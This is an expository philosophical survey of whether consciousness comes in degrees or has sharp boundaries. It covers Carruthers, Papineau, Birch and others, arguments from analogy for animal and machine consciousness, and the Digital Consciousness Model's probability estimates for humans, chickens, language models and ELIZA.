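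Doctors often rank patients' states of consciousness on a single scale, from deep coma through the minimally conscious state to alert wakefulness. Tim Bayne and colleagues object that consciousness has several dimensions, so one state can be higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. Under psychedelic drugs, for example, perception and imagination seem to become richer while attention and self-control get worse. It is hard to say whether someone in that condition is more or less conscious than usual.

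Suppose that only two dimensions matter, richness and control, and that four states have these invented scores:

| State | Richness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| A+ | 9 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

A and B are both higher than C on each dimension, so both count as more conscious than C. Between A and B, the answer depends on how we combine the scores. If richness has weight w and control has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

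A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w

A has the higher total when w exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43). If every acceptable weight is above 3/7, A is more conscious than B. If some acceptable weights are above it and others below, it is vague which is more conscious. If there is no acceptable way of combining the dimensions, neither is more conscious than the other.

According to Páleník, critics of Bayne and colleagues reply that having several dimensions does not make "more conscious than" meaningless, because some pairs may still have a clear order. The comparisons with C illustrate this. But A and B need not be equally conscious just because neither is more conscious than the other. Suppose we call one state more conscious than another only when it is higher on both dimensions. Then neither A nor B is more conscious than the other, and the same is true of B and A+, yet A+ is more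 conscious than A. So "neither is more conscious than the other" is a non-transitive relation here, even though no difference is too small to count.

Lee raises the possibility that consciousness has a very large number of dimensions. If a system had to be ahead on all of them to count as more conscious, we could hardly ever compare two systems. Suppose that either system is equally likely to be ahead on each of n dimensions, independently of the others. The chance that one of them is ahead on every dimension is:

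2 × (½)ⁿ

With two dimensions this is one half, and with ten it is 1 in 512. Real dimensions are probably not independent, so comparisons may be easier than this suggests.

Lee also warns against inferring that a property has several dimensions because the things that have it do. A box has length, width and height, but its volume is a single number. Similarly, animals' experiences could differ in many ways even if their amounts of consciousness could be ranked in a single order. Integrated Information Theory measures the amount of consciousness with a single number, but it implies that a grid of simple logic gates can have an arbitrarily large amount even when it is processing nothing.

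### Borderline cases and moral obligations

Many people think that only conscious beings have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Birch worries about what follows if there are borderline cases of consciousness. If it is indeterminate whether a lobster, for example, feels anything, then it may also be indeterminate whether we have an obligation not to drop it into boiling water. Simon notes that similar questions arise about fetuses and patients in a vegetative state.

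Birch's worry is about borderline cases rather than ignorance. He thinks there is enough evidence of consciousness in fish for animal welfare laws to protect them, although the scientific question is still open. That caution makes sense when the fish may in fact be suffering. In a true borderline case, the animal does not determinately suffer, so further research could not reveal that it does.

Birch suggests that such cases put pressure on materialists to develop a theory of degrees of moral status that in some way match the steps from nonconscious to conscious. The lobster's interests might then count for something, but less than a dog's. Such a theory would need to explain why an indeterminate claim on us is a weaker one. An animal with faint but determinate experience might have a weak claim because it has little to lose, but that doesn't explain why an animal that does not determinately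 have any experience would have one. He observes that dualists have a simpler moral world because they can keep the boundary between conscious and nonconscious sharp, though they have to believe in more kinds of things.

In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough proposes that moral status partly determines which systems are conscious. If so, moral reasons for protecting lobsters could help settle whether they are conscious, and fewer cases might remain indeterminate. But whether boiling water hurts a lobster would then depend partly on moral facts, and many people will think the dependence runs the other way.

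We can often act well even when it is indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. A cook who leaves the lobster alone, or reliably stuns it first, avoids causing the suffering at issue whether or not the lobster counts as conscious. This works as long as the precaution requires little sacrifice. If protecting a borderline animal means harming a creature that determinately suffers, we can't avoid the problem this way, and we would need to know how much weight to give the borderline animal's claim to protection.

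## Whether similarity to humans leaves a fact to be discovered

Peter Carruthers agrees with gradualists that animal minds resemble ours to varying degrees, with no obvious place to draw a line. But he thinks consciousness can't come in degrees, so he concludes that there is no fact about whether animals are conscious, rather than that they have an intermediate amount of consciousness. If he is right, scientists could learn everything about how a lobster's mind works and there would still be no answer to whether it feels anything.

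### Carruthers's argument from resemblance

The reasoning in *The Negative Semantic Argument* can be set out in five steps:

1. Every mental state either is phenomenally conscious or is not.
2. In humans, phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than globally broadcast nonconceptual content.
3. Broadcasting is all or nothing in humans, but animals' minds resemble ours to varying degrees and in different respects.
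4. Nothing in our concept of consciousness fixes how much resemblance is enough, or in which respects.
5. So there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

Nonconceptual content is perceptual detail that goes beyond a person's concepts, such as an exact shade they have no name for. Global broadcasting is the brain-wide sharing of information described by global workspace theory, and in humans it reaches the systems for thinking about one's own mind. Carruthers can't count all nonconceptual content as conscious, because the signals that guide your hand towards a cup also carry fine detail but are unconscious.

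Many people think that experience must involve something extra, contrary to the "nothing more" in premise 2, because they can imagine a zombie whose brain broadcasts information but which feels nothing. Carruthers attributes this ability to how we think about our own experiences. Someone looking at a tomato can think "this experience" without using any concept of brains or information. No description of her brain logically implies that thought, so she can always imagine the brain process without "this". On this explanation, which philosophers call the phenomenal concept strategy, the gap is between two ways of thinking rather than two kinds of property.

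If consciousness is not an extra property beyond the workings of a mind, someone who knew exactly how a salmon's mind works and how it differs from ours would have nothing left to find out about whether the salmon is conscious. Calling it conscious would only classify it. If we declared that a certain degree of resemblance to humans is enough, we would be stipulating that threshold rather than discovering it.

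In a 2017 talk, *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers considered the alternative that an animal is conscious to the degree that its mind resembles the human broadcasting system. He allowed that only our concept of consciousness might be all or nothing, while the property it refers to varies between species. He objected that there is no single measure of similarity to discover, and that nothing determines how little resemblance counts as zero. But Godfrey-Smith also rejects a single scale and still thinks consciousness comes in degrees, so Carruthers's case against gradualism depends mainly on premise 1.

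Carruthers also considered putting the boundary at the midpoint, so that an animal's state would be conscious if it was more like conscious than unconscious human perception. Similarly, a shade between red and yellow might count as red if it is closer to pure red. The rule fails for things unlike both standards. If "red" meant "closer to pure red than to pure blue", yellow might count as red.

The midpoint also depends on how much weight each respect gets. Suppose that conscious human perception scores 1, and unconscious human perception 0, for both availability to decision-making and availability to self-reflection. An animal's perception scores 0.8 for decision-making and 0.1 for self-reflection. If decision-making has weight w and self-reflection has weight 1 − w, its total is:

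0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.7w

The total is above the midpoint of 0.5 only if w is greater than 4/7 (about 0.57). An animal that scored 0.9 and 0.6 would be above the midpoint whatever the weights. Black writes in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness* that Carruthers accepts that scientists could call an animal conscious if every reasonable weighting gave that answer. Carruthers expects very few animals to qualify, and perhaps none.

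### Whether an animal has a state "like this"

Carruthers gives a second argument in *The Positive Semantic Argument*. Barcellos (2025) points out in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* that the argument doesn't assume consciousness is all or nothing. It concerns what would make it true that a monkey has a state like "this", where "this" is one's own experience.

You might visit part of a city and decide it is the sort of neighbourhood you want to live in. You may be unable to say why, and no single feature need explain your reaction. Another neighbourhood is "of this sort" if someone with your dispositions to judge would say so after visiting it. Carruthers thinks "this experience" works in much the same way. On his view, a monkey has states like this if your dispositions to judge, placed in the monkey's mind, would lead it to judge that it has them.

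But a monkey with those dispositions could reflect on its own perceptions as humans do, and it would no longer have a monkey's mind, so we can't use the test to determine whether the actual monkey is conscious. In his review of Carruthers's *Human and Animal Minds*, Simon gives the example of a goldfish. If we imagine a goldfish with the necessary abilities, it will correctly judge that it is conscious, whatever the real goldfish is like. Whether any particular state of the goldfish counts as conscious depends on which imaginary version we choose.

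A reader of Carruthers's post asked whether the example shows only that monkeys lack the concept of consciousness. Carruthers replied that the concept is first-personal, so a question about another mind can only be a question about how one's own dispositions to judge would operate in that mind. This doesn't seem to follow. We can't find out whether a closed cupboard is dark by asking what we would see with a lamp inside, but there is still a fact about whether it is dark. Carruthers could answer that darkness is independent of our judgements, whereas he has already denied that experience involves any further property. His test is therefore convincing only if our dispositions to judge determine which states count as "this".

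### What fixes the reference of "this"

Simon doubts that they are. Our dispositions to use a word generally don't fully determine what it refers to, so something else must help. According to one theory, called reference magnetism, words tend to refer to natural categories even when other categories fit our usage equally well. "This experience" might then refer to the most natural category that fits human experience, and that category might include many animals. Even if we didn't know which category it was, there would still be a fact about it.

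Carruthers discusses two such categories. One contains any system that coordinates the parts of a mind around a single set of representations. The other contains only attention-like networks that do this. Simon thinks that many animals would be determinately conscious under either category. Carruthers rejects both because neither explains why people find consciousness puzzling, and because people who think "this experience" don't intend to pick out a natural category. Reference magnetism avoids the second objection because it doesn't require that intention. But it settles the question only if one category is clearly more natural than the rest, and Simon doesn't show that one is.

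Barcellos reports a related objection from Birch. When people think "this experience", they intend to refer to how it feels, not to information that is broadcast. If intentions fix the reference, as Barcellos takes Carruthers to believe, the concept seems to refer to the felt properties whose existence Carruthers denies. Carruthers could reply that intentions alone don't fix the reference, but then he would find it harder to dismiss natural categories.

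### Giving up determinacy or giving up sharpness

Most people find it hard to believe that consciousness could be partly present, and just as hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a cat feels pain. Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard for treating the first intuition as one that future science could not overturn while expecting us to abandon the second. Michel (2021), in a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, agrees and says that if he had to give up one of the two intuitions, he would accept graded consciousness.

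The charge is serious because without premise 1, the same facts about animals would fit gradualism. Carruthers can say that his theory explains why consciousness seems all or nothing, since the human brain either broadcasts a piece of information or doesn't. But this supports premise 1 only for humans, and the argument needs it to hold for salmon too.

Simon finds a further tension, because Carruthers says there is no fact about whether young infants and some people with brain damage are conscious. If their consciousness is not all or nothing, premise 1 is false. If it is all or nothing even though there is no fact about it, Carruthers can't criticise rival theories for leaving some cases unsettled. Simon suggests restricting premise 1 to the claim that each mental state of a determinately conscious being is either determinately conscious or determinately not. This removes the tension, but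 a gradualist could accept the restricted premise because it no longer rules out borderline conscious animals.

Birch also thinks that Carruthers is too quick to dismiss the possibility that consciousness depends on a core broadcast mechanism that many animals determinately share. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes this mechanism as integrating information from perception, emotion and memory and sending it to other systems. Species could share the mechanism even if the systems that receive the information, such as those for speech and planning, differ greatly between them.

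Researchers can investigate this possibility. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (2023) proposes that in basal vertebrates, the counterpart of the hippocampus, which handles memory for events, functions as a global workspace, and this proposal has testable predictions. Black adds that Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, think many nonhuman animals are conscious.

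Michel is sceptical about the core mechanism because it is unclear which features of the workspace are essential, and we can't easily test for them in animals without already knowing which animals are conscious. Attention and working memory might also vary by degrees. He would rather question the workspace theory. In most experiments that support it, the stimuli people fail to see also produce weaker signals in the brain, so the differences researchers find may reflect how well people can process a stimulus rather than whether they experience it.

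### Whether other people are conscious

If resemblance to adult human minds can't settle whether animals are conscious, it may not settle whether other people are either. Black points out that human minds also differ from one another. Your broadcasting system may serve slightly different abilities from mine, and Carruthers's reasoning gives me no way to decide how similar it must be to mine for you to be conscious. I would know that I am conscious, but there would be no fact about whether anyone whose mind works differently is conscious.

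Carruthers could answer that ordinary adults are so alike that every reasonable weighting gives the same result. This seems a good reply for healthy adults, but it doesn't help with people who can't speak. Dehaene thinks a theory of consciousness should help doctors distinguish a vegetative state from minimal awareness. Black argues that researchers must also know which people are not conscious, since they develop their theories by comparing them with people who are. Carruthers accepts that there is no answer to whether some patients are conscious, and thinks our intuitions about them carry no weight.

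Michel raises a similar problem about unconscious processes in a healthy person. A bee's tiny brain may broadcast information on a small scale. Human brains contain many broadcasts of this size, for example in the pathway that guides hand movements. If there is a fact about whether these human broadcasts are conscious in their own right, it is unclear why there isn't one about the bee. If there is no fact about the human broadcasts, experiments can't compare conscious with unconscious processing, and the theory loses its evidence.

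Black himself responds by rejecting premise 4. He thinks we can learn something about what consciousness does from introspection. On his view, experience presents a unified, constantly updated map of one's body and surroundings, and makes it available for decisions. If so, our concept of consciousness favours some respects of similarity over others. Black treats these functions as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so we could rule out a system that lacks them, but we couldn't prove that a salmon is conscious by showing that it has them.

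### Papineau and the silicon copy

Carruthers thinks we know which property consciousness is in humans but not how far it extends, whereas Papineau thinks our concepts don't single out one property even in humans. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he asks how researchers could discover what pain is. They would look for a physical property, P, that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. If they found one, people in pain would also share a more abstract property, S, the way the parts of P are organised, whatever they are made of. Every human report would fit P and S equally well.

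A silicon copy of a person would have S without P, but its reports would not settle whether pain is P or S. Because the copy is organised like us, it will say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it, whichever pain is. We would already have to know which one pain is to know what the copy's words mean. The same problem arises if surgeons replace a person's pain system with silicon.

| | Has P | Has S | In pain if pain is P | In pain if pain is S |
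|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pricked with a pin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silicon copy pricked with a pin | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stone | No | No | No | No |

Papineau concludes that there is no fact about whether the copy is in pain. He compares the word "pain" with an Arctic word for whale oil, an example from the philosopher Ned Block. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked like whale oil. Until then, nobody had needed to decide whether the word referred to a substance with a certain origin or chemistry, which would exclude the new product, or to anything with the right appearance and use, which would include it.

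With whale oil, it is unsettled which kind of property matters, whereas the vagueness of "bald" is about how little hair is little enough. Even if P and S both had exact boundaries, the silicon copy would still be an unsettled case. In a series of men with less and less hair, the doubtful cases lie in the middle, and the man with no hair is clearly bald. But if we replace a person's neurons one by one, the system at the end, with no neurons left, is itself a doubtful case. It would be doubtful even without the series of small steps, so the problem doesn't depend on a tolerance premise.

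Papineau extends the point to consciousness in general. He holds that the copy's condition is definite, and that only our word "conscious" fails to settle whether that condition is similar enough to ours. Many people will object that there must be a fact about whether the copy feels anything. Papineau attributes their sense that a question remains to an unnoticed dualism, and compares them to someone who knows the new oil's chemistry, origin and uses but still wants to know whether it is really whale oil. Carruthers also rejects dualism but disagrees about the copy. He thinks that a being with exactly our functions and representations would be puzzled by its own experiences for the same reasons as we are, and that it therefore has whatever we have.

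### Can pain be a physical property if no physical property is pain?

Papineau believes that pain is identical to some material property, but denies that any particular property is definitely the one. In *Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity*, Bermúdez (2004) argues that Papineau can't consistently hold both that phenomenal concepts are vague and that they refer to material properties identical to phenomenal ones. If "pain" refers to a material property, there seems to be one that it definitely refers to.

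Mole offers a repair in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*. Suppose a large company buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere. It may be indeterminate whether the new beer is still Jones's beer, and therefore which property the name "Jones's beer" referred to before the sale. But people who pointed to a pint before the sale and called it Jones's beer were right. The name refers to some property on every acceptable way of making it precise, though not to the same property on all of them.

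In the same way, "pain refers to a material property" can be true even if "pain refers to P" and "pain refers to S" are both unsettled. Supervaluationists reason this way when they say that some system is the last conscious one, although it isn't true of any particular system that it is the last. Mole notes that Papineau doesn't have to accept supervaluationism in general. He could say only that "pain" refers to a material property on every acceptable way of making the word precise.

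This makes Papineau's view consistent, but it doesn't show that our concept is unsettled in the way he claims. Antony, in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), concludes that Papineau's argument does not establish that it is. Simon's point about reference also applies here. If the concept refers to whichever of P and S is more natural, there is a fact about whether it applies to the silicon copy, even if no experiment on humans could reveal it.

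### Whether imprecision shows that nothing is conscious

In *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis goes further and concludes from the imprecision of "conscious" that consciousness in the ordinary sense doesn't exist. He argues that definitions such as "what it is like to be" something are imprecise, but people who ask whether an animal is conscious assume the word is precise enough for the question to have an answer. In his view, a property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge could precisely classify everything by whether, and how far, it has the property, and no definition of consciousness allows this.

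Anthis's standard for existence is so strict that, taken literally, it would imply that baldness does not exist, although many men are clearly bald. Someone could grant that "conscious" is imprecise and still say that it applies to a person with toothache. His point is stronger against the assumption that the question "Is this system conscious?" always has a hidden answer, and one can give up that assumption while accepting that people have experiences.

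Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, think the choice between denying consciousness and identifying it with something physical is a choice about words. Physicists said that caloric, the supposed heat fluid, did not exist once they found that heat is not a fluid, but astronomers went on believing in stars after finding that they are not fixed to celestial spheres. Brown and Papineau argue that nothing in earlier usage forced either decision. Physicists could have kept "caloric" as a name for the energy involved in heat.

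They apply this to philosophers who agree that everything is physical but disagree about whether consciousness exists. If they are right, imprecision neither establishes nor refutes eliminativism. But the choice seems less open for consciousness than for caloric if examples such as tastes and dreams fix what "consciousness" means.

### What remains to be discovered

Carruthers thinks scientists can still find out what a bee perceives, remembers and wants, and how its mind is organised. They lose only the reason to pay special attention to features that are conscious in humans. He sees no reason to study broadcasting in other species more closely than, say, the systems that guide their movements.

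Papineau leaves more room for research on consciousness itself, because experiments can rule out candidates for what consciousness is. Patients who take morphine for an existing pain sometimes report that they still feel it but that it no longer bothers them, so any brain process that occurs only when pain is bothersome can't be pain itself. An animal with every property that survived such tests would be conscious on any acceptable reading of the word, an animal with none of them would not be, and only animals with some of them would remain unsettled. For Birch and Simon, even these cases may have an answer, if animals share a core mechanism or if the concept of consciousness refers to a natural category.

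If there is no such answer, we could still draw a line by stipulation, and we could have good reasons for drawing it in a particular place. Astronomers had good reasons to keep using the word "star", and biologists might find one type of broadcasting system so useful for explaining behaviour that they reserved "conscious" for animals that have it. A line drawn at a midpoint that depends on one choice of weights would be harder to defend.

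A stipulated line is less useful for deciding how to treat animals. If legislators drew it to include the animals they already wanted to protect, they couldn't cite consciousness as the reason for protecting them. Carruthers avoids this problem by arguing that we can reasonably feel sympathy for an animal because of what it wants and needs, whether or not it is conscious. But as Simon observes, Carruthers doesn't rule out moral theories on which only conscious suffering is bad. Anyone who holds such a theory and accepts Carruthers's conclusion must say there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad, and stipulating a meaning for "conscious" would not supply one.

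## Similarity as evidence for consciousness in animals and machines

If Carruthers is right that there is often no fact about whether an animal is conscious, no evidence could settle the question in those cases. Most researchers assume that there is a fact, and they treat an animal's or a machine's similarity to humans as evidence about it. This is different from claiming that similarity to humans makes a system conscious to some degree. A slight similarity may be weak evidence that a system is conscious, but it doesn't imply that the system is only slightly conscious.

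### Probability and degree

The probability that an animal is conscious is different from its degree of consciousness. A doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's wrist is broken doesn't think the wrist is 10% broken. Similarly, someone who gives a crab a 10% chance of being conscious may think it has either vivid experiences or none. A crab with a low degree of consciousness would definitely have some experience, though not much. Better evidence should usually move the probability towards 0 or 1, but it wouldn't change how conscious the crab is.

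We can also be unsure about the degree. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the crab has no consciousness, a 30% chance that it has a degree of 0.2, and a 10% chance that it has a degree of 0.5. The probability that the crab is conscious is then 0.4, but its expected degree of consciousness is much lower:

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.11

Probability can fall smoothly along a chain of systems even if consciousness stops at a sharp boundary. Suppose we know that consciousness stops at one of the ten steps in a chain of eleven systems, but have no idea which. We then give each step a probability of 1/10 of being the boundary. System 2 is conscious unless the boundary is the first step, so its probability of being conscious is 0.9. For system 3, the boundary could be either of the first two steps, so the probability is 0.8, and so on down to 0 for system 11. Someone who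 thinks consciousness comes in degrees could use the same numbers for how conscious each system is. A smooth decline in probability is therefore no evidence that consciousness itself is graded.

### Why the argument from analogy does not chain

The traditional way to infer consciousness from similarity is the argument from analogy. Negro and Mudrik (2025), in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, give a version that comes to this:

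1. In humans, certain observable features reliably go with consciousness.
2. Another system has similar features.
3. So that system is probably conscious.

The features can be neural or behavioural. Premise 1 requires a case in which we already know when consciousness is present, and Negro and Mudrik use neurotypical adult humans. As in the argument from dogs to fish to insects, we can't use an animal whose consciousness we have only inferred as a new paradigm case.

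Suppose someone argues that a rat is conscious because its brain has a structure like ours, that a robot is conscious because it steers around obstacles like the rat, and that an office computer is conscious because it has the same processor as the robot. Each system resembles the one before it, but in a different respect each time, as in a chain of objects with overlapping features. To find out how much support each system really gets, we have to go back to humans at every step:

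- **The rat.** Blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex, gives us some reason to think that the cortex matters. A rat has a cortex too.
- **The robot.** The robot shares only the steering with the rat, so we have to ask whether steering goes with consciousness in humans. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, mentions a man with blindsight who avoided the obstacles in a long corridor, apparently without any experience of seeing them. The human case therefore gives the robot little support.
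- **The office computer.** No human brain contains a processor of this kind, so humans can't show us that it goes with consciousness.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it in a conscious system divided by the probability of finding it in a nonconscious one. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the initial odds of consciousness by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Suppose that each system initially has a 1/6 probability of being conscious, or odds of 0.2.

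| System | Ratio for brain structure | Ratio for steering | Combined ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Office computer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The robot ends up less likely to be conscious than it was at the start, even though it resembles a rat that is very probably conscious. Anyone who treats the rat as a new known case is using evidence about the rat's cortex to support a claim about a robot that has no cortex. (Multiplying the ratios also assumes that brain structure and steering are independent pieces of evidence.)

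To look for better evidence of consciousness than steering around obstacles, researchers can compare conscious and unconscious perception in the same people. When an image is masked so that people don't consciously see it, they lose some abilities but keep others. According to Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, the lost abilities include learning quickly that a pattern has reversed and combining information from different senses. An animal with a cluster of these abilities has a better claim to be conscious than one that merely avoids obstacles, especially if masking removes them in the animal too.

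Starting from humans may still bias the results. *Can a marker approach exclude?* warns that human intuitions may be reliable for only an unrepresentative subset of the features that go with consciousness across species. If so, an animal that lacks the signs we know from humans might have others that we don't recognise.

### Combining analogy with explanation

Even if we compare every system directly with humans, there will always be differences, and analogy alone doesn't tell us which ones matter. One alternative is inference to the best explanation, also called abduction. Someone who finds the streets wet in the morning infers that it rained overnight, because rain best explains the wet streets. Similarly, one might infer that an animal is conscious because consciousness best explains its behaviour.

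Negro and Mudrik object that this reasoning is circular when used alone. Scientists develop and test their theories of consciousness on humans, and whether the same explanation works for other systems is the very thing in dispute. They argue that the strongest method combines the two kinds of reasoning, which they call analogical abduction:

1. A system has observable features similar to those of humans.
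2. In humans, a good model explains how these features are connected to consciousness.
3. If the system is conscious, a similar connection would hold between its features and its consciousness.
4. This hypothesis is better than any other.
5. So the system is probably conscious.

An animal's or machine's resemblance to humans gives us a reason to consider whether it is conscious, and we can use a model of consciousness to determine which resemblances matter. Suppose that conscious perception in humans consists of feedback loops in the sensory areas of the brain, as Lamme's theory implies. An animal with similar loops would then be a good candidate for consciousness, however much it differed from us in other ways.

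Shared ancestry can make this hypothesis better than its rivals. If two related species have the same ability, and that ability is connected with consciousness in one of them, the simplest explanation may be that both species inherited the ability and that connection. Otherwise the ability must have evolved twice, once with consciousness and once without it.

This reason doesn't extend to machines, which share no evolutionary history with us. Negro and Mudrik add that people disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of, and that engineers may deliberately give a machine the features we would count as evidence.

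Analogical abduction would also avoid the problem with chains if a model specified exactly which structure mattered, because exact sameness of structure is transitive. But Negro and Mudrik accept that structural similarity comes in degrees and that nobody has established a "similarity threshold" above which the inference is justified.

They think that without an agreed theory of human consciousness, these arguments can usually justify taking seriously the hypothesis that a system is conscious, but not accepting it. That may be enough to decide on precautions, but not to determine where consciousness begins. Negro has since applied the method to human fetuses in *An analogical abductive argument to assess fetal consciousness* (2026).

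### When the mechanisms differ

A machine might behave just like a conscious animal but work in a completely different way. In a paper accepted by the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, Mckilliam argues that if the mechanisms differ profoundly, behaviour is no longer evidence of experience.

One of his examples is about chillies. If you pick a chilli from a bush and find it hot, you can reasonably expect the others to be hot, because they grew on the same plant in the same conditions. If you then learn that someone grafted a different variety onto one side of the bush, you lose your reason to expect the chillies there to be hot, but you haven't learned that they are mild. Similarly, discovering that a machine works very differently from us would remove the support that its behaviour had seemed to provide for thinking it conscious, but it wouldn't show that the machine is nonconscious.

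Behaviour would still be good evidence of consciousness if nothing could behave that way without experience. Mckilliam doubts that we could establish this. We can't do it by reflecting on our concepts, since zombies seem conceivable. We can't easily do it by experiment either, because we would first need to know whether creatures with very different mechanisms are conscious.

One could reply that experience itself explains behaviour. In Birch's dialogue, one character says that he went back to a museum because he had enjoyed his last visit, and he thinks that excitement best explains why a dog chases a ball. Mckilliam answers that an intelligent being without experiences could explain most of our behaviour without supposing that we have any. Even if enjoyment explains why people return to museums, a machine that works very differently might return for another reason, so the reply supports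 the case for consciousness in dogs more than in machines.

Mckilliam does not think that a different material alone makes a mechanism profoundly different. He compares three mousetraps. A snap trap detects a mouse with a trigger and holds it with a bar. In a bucket trap, a can on a stick turns under the mouse's weight and drops it into a bucket. Both have a part that detects the mouse and a part that detains it, so one model describes how both work. A glue trap also catches mice, but no part of it detects them.

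An animal or a machine passes the test if a model of conscious processing in humans corresponds, at least roughly, to parts and activities inside it. Fish have no neocortex, but Mckilliam thinks the global workspace model fits their brains reasonably well. A brain whose neurons have all been replaced by equivalent chips would presumably pass too. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, also argue that consciousness can arise in different physical media, although this wouldn't show that any particular machine is conscious.

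"Breaks" may be too strong a word, since a model can fit a system more or less well. If we gradually changed a brain's mechanisms while its behaviour stayed the same, the behaviour would probably become steadily weaker evidence of consciousness. Mckilliam's argument shows that the behaviour can eventually stop being evidence, but not at which point in the series this happens.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

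Researchers at Rethink Priorities and elsewhere have tried to quantify this kind of evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, published in January 2026, covers four systems: humans, chickens, the large language models of 2024, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The model combines 13 "stances", which are theories or looser views about what counts as evidence of consciousness.

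Two of these stances concern overall similarity. On the biological analogy stance, the strongest evidence is similarity to living organisms that we know to be conscious. On the computational analogy stance, the strongest evidence is similarity to how humans process information. Each stance also gives some weight to the other kind of similarity, so they overlap.

The calculation has four stages:

1. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each of 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds or solving unfamiliar visual puzzles.
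2. The indicators provide evidence about 20 broader features, such as intelligence, attention and biological similarity.
3. On each stance, these features raise or lower the probability of consciousness by different amounts. Every system starts at 1/6.
4. The results for the 13 stances are averaged, with more weight for those that a separate group of 13 experts found more plausible.

| System | Median probability of consciousness | Approximate likelihood ratio |
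|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 |

For humans, the final odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Dividing that by the initial odds of 0.2 gives the ratio of 28.33. (ELIZA's median would give a ratio of about 0.03, so the published figures don't match exactly.) The evidence counts against consciousness in the language models, but much less strongly than it does for ELIZA.

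The averages hide large differences between stances. The language models' median was 0.57 on the stance that emphasises cognitive complexity, but only 0.02 on the biological analogy stance. They also scored low on the computational analogy stance, because they resemble humans more in what they can do than in how they do it. Chickens scored above the language models on every stance except cognitive complexity and the one based on seeming like a person. Chickens and language models both resemble humans, but mostly in different respects, so evidence for consciousness in one is not automatically evidence for it in the other.

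The developers don't endorse the claim that language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. The starting value of 1/6 is largely arbitrary, and if it were 1/2, the result for humans would rise from 0.85 to 0.95. The developers put more trust in the direction of the evidence and the ranking of the systems, which generally stayed the same when they tried other starting values.

They also acknowledge several problems with the data and method. Sixteen experts answered questions about the language models, though ten answered only some of the questions, and two answered questions about chickens. The developers supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves. Some indicators, such as whether a system has preferences, depend on contested theories. The model treats related indicators as independent, which risks counting the same evidence twice.

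The result for humans may seem surprisingly low, but the model leaves out what people know from their own experience. Leaving this out makes the comparison between systems fairer, but it also removes the known case that the argument from analogy depends on. The developers had to rely on the literature and expert advice to decide how strong each piece of evidence is, and they can't check their choices against a list of systems known to be conscious or nonconscious.

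Love (2026) argues in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* that this problem is permanent. Science, he says, relies on evidence available to any observer, whereas experience is available only to the one who has it, so science can't settle whether a machine or an animal is conscious. He calls a similar project by Butlin and colleagues, which also draws indicators from several theories, "a surrender". If he is right, more surveys won't validate the model. But as Love acknowledges, we also judge by analogy that other people are conscious. Lack of proof doesn't make all such judgements equally doubtful.

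### What the model can show about a boundary

The model assumes that every system either is or isn't conscious, so it can't show that consciousness has a sharp boundary. Its developers suggest that people who reject this assumption might read the results as degrees of determinacy, or as expected amounts of consciousness. But relabeling the final numbers wouldn't be enough, because the likelihood ratios compare conscious systems with nonconscious ones. One would also have to say what those ratios mean for systems that are neither, or that are conscious to different degrees.

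Four systems don't form a chain either. If researchers ran the model on a long line of ancestors, the probabilities would probably change gradually because the indicators would, whether or not there was a first conscious animal. A sudden change would be more informative because it would mean that many indicators had appeared together, which Schwitzgebel says we should expect if consciousness begins the way water freezes. But consciousness might still have begun before or after this change in the evidence.

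The model is more useful for finding out why people disagree about the systems in between. Someone who thinks intelligence matters most will tend to rank a language model above a chicken, and someone who thinks biology matters most will do the reverse, even if they agree about every indicator. More facts about chickens or language models might not bring their views closer, because they disagree about which similarities to humans count.
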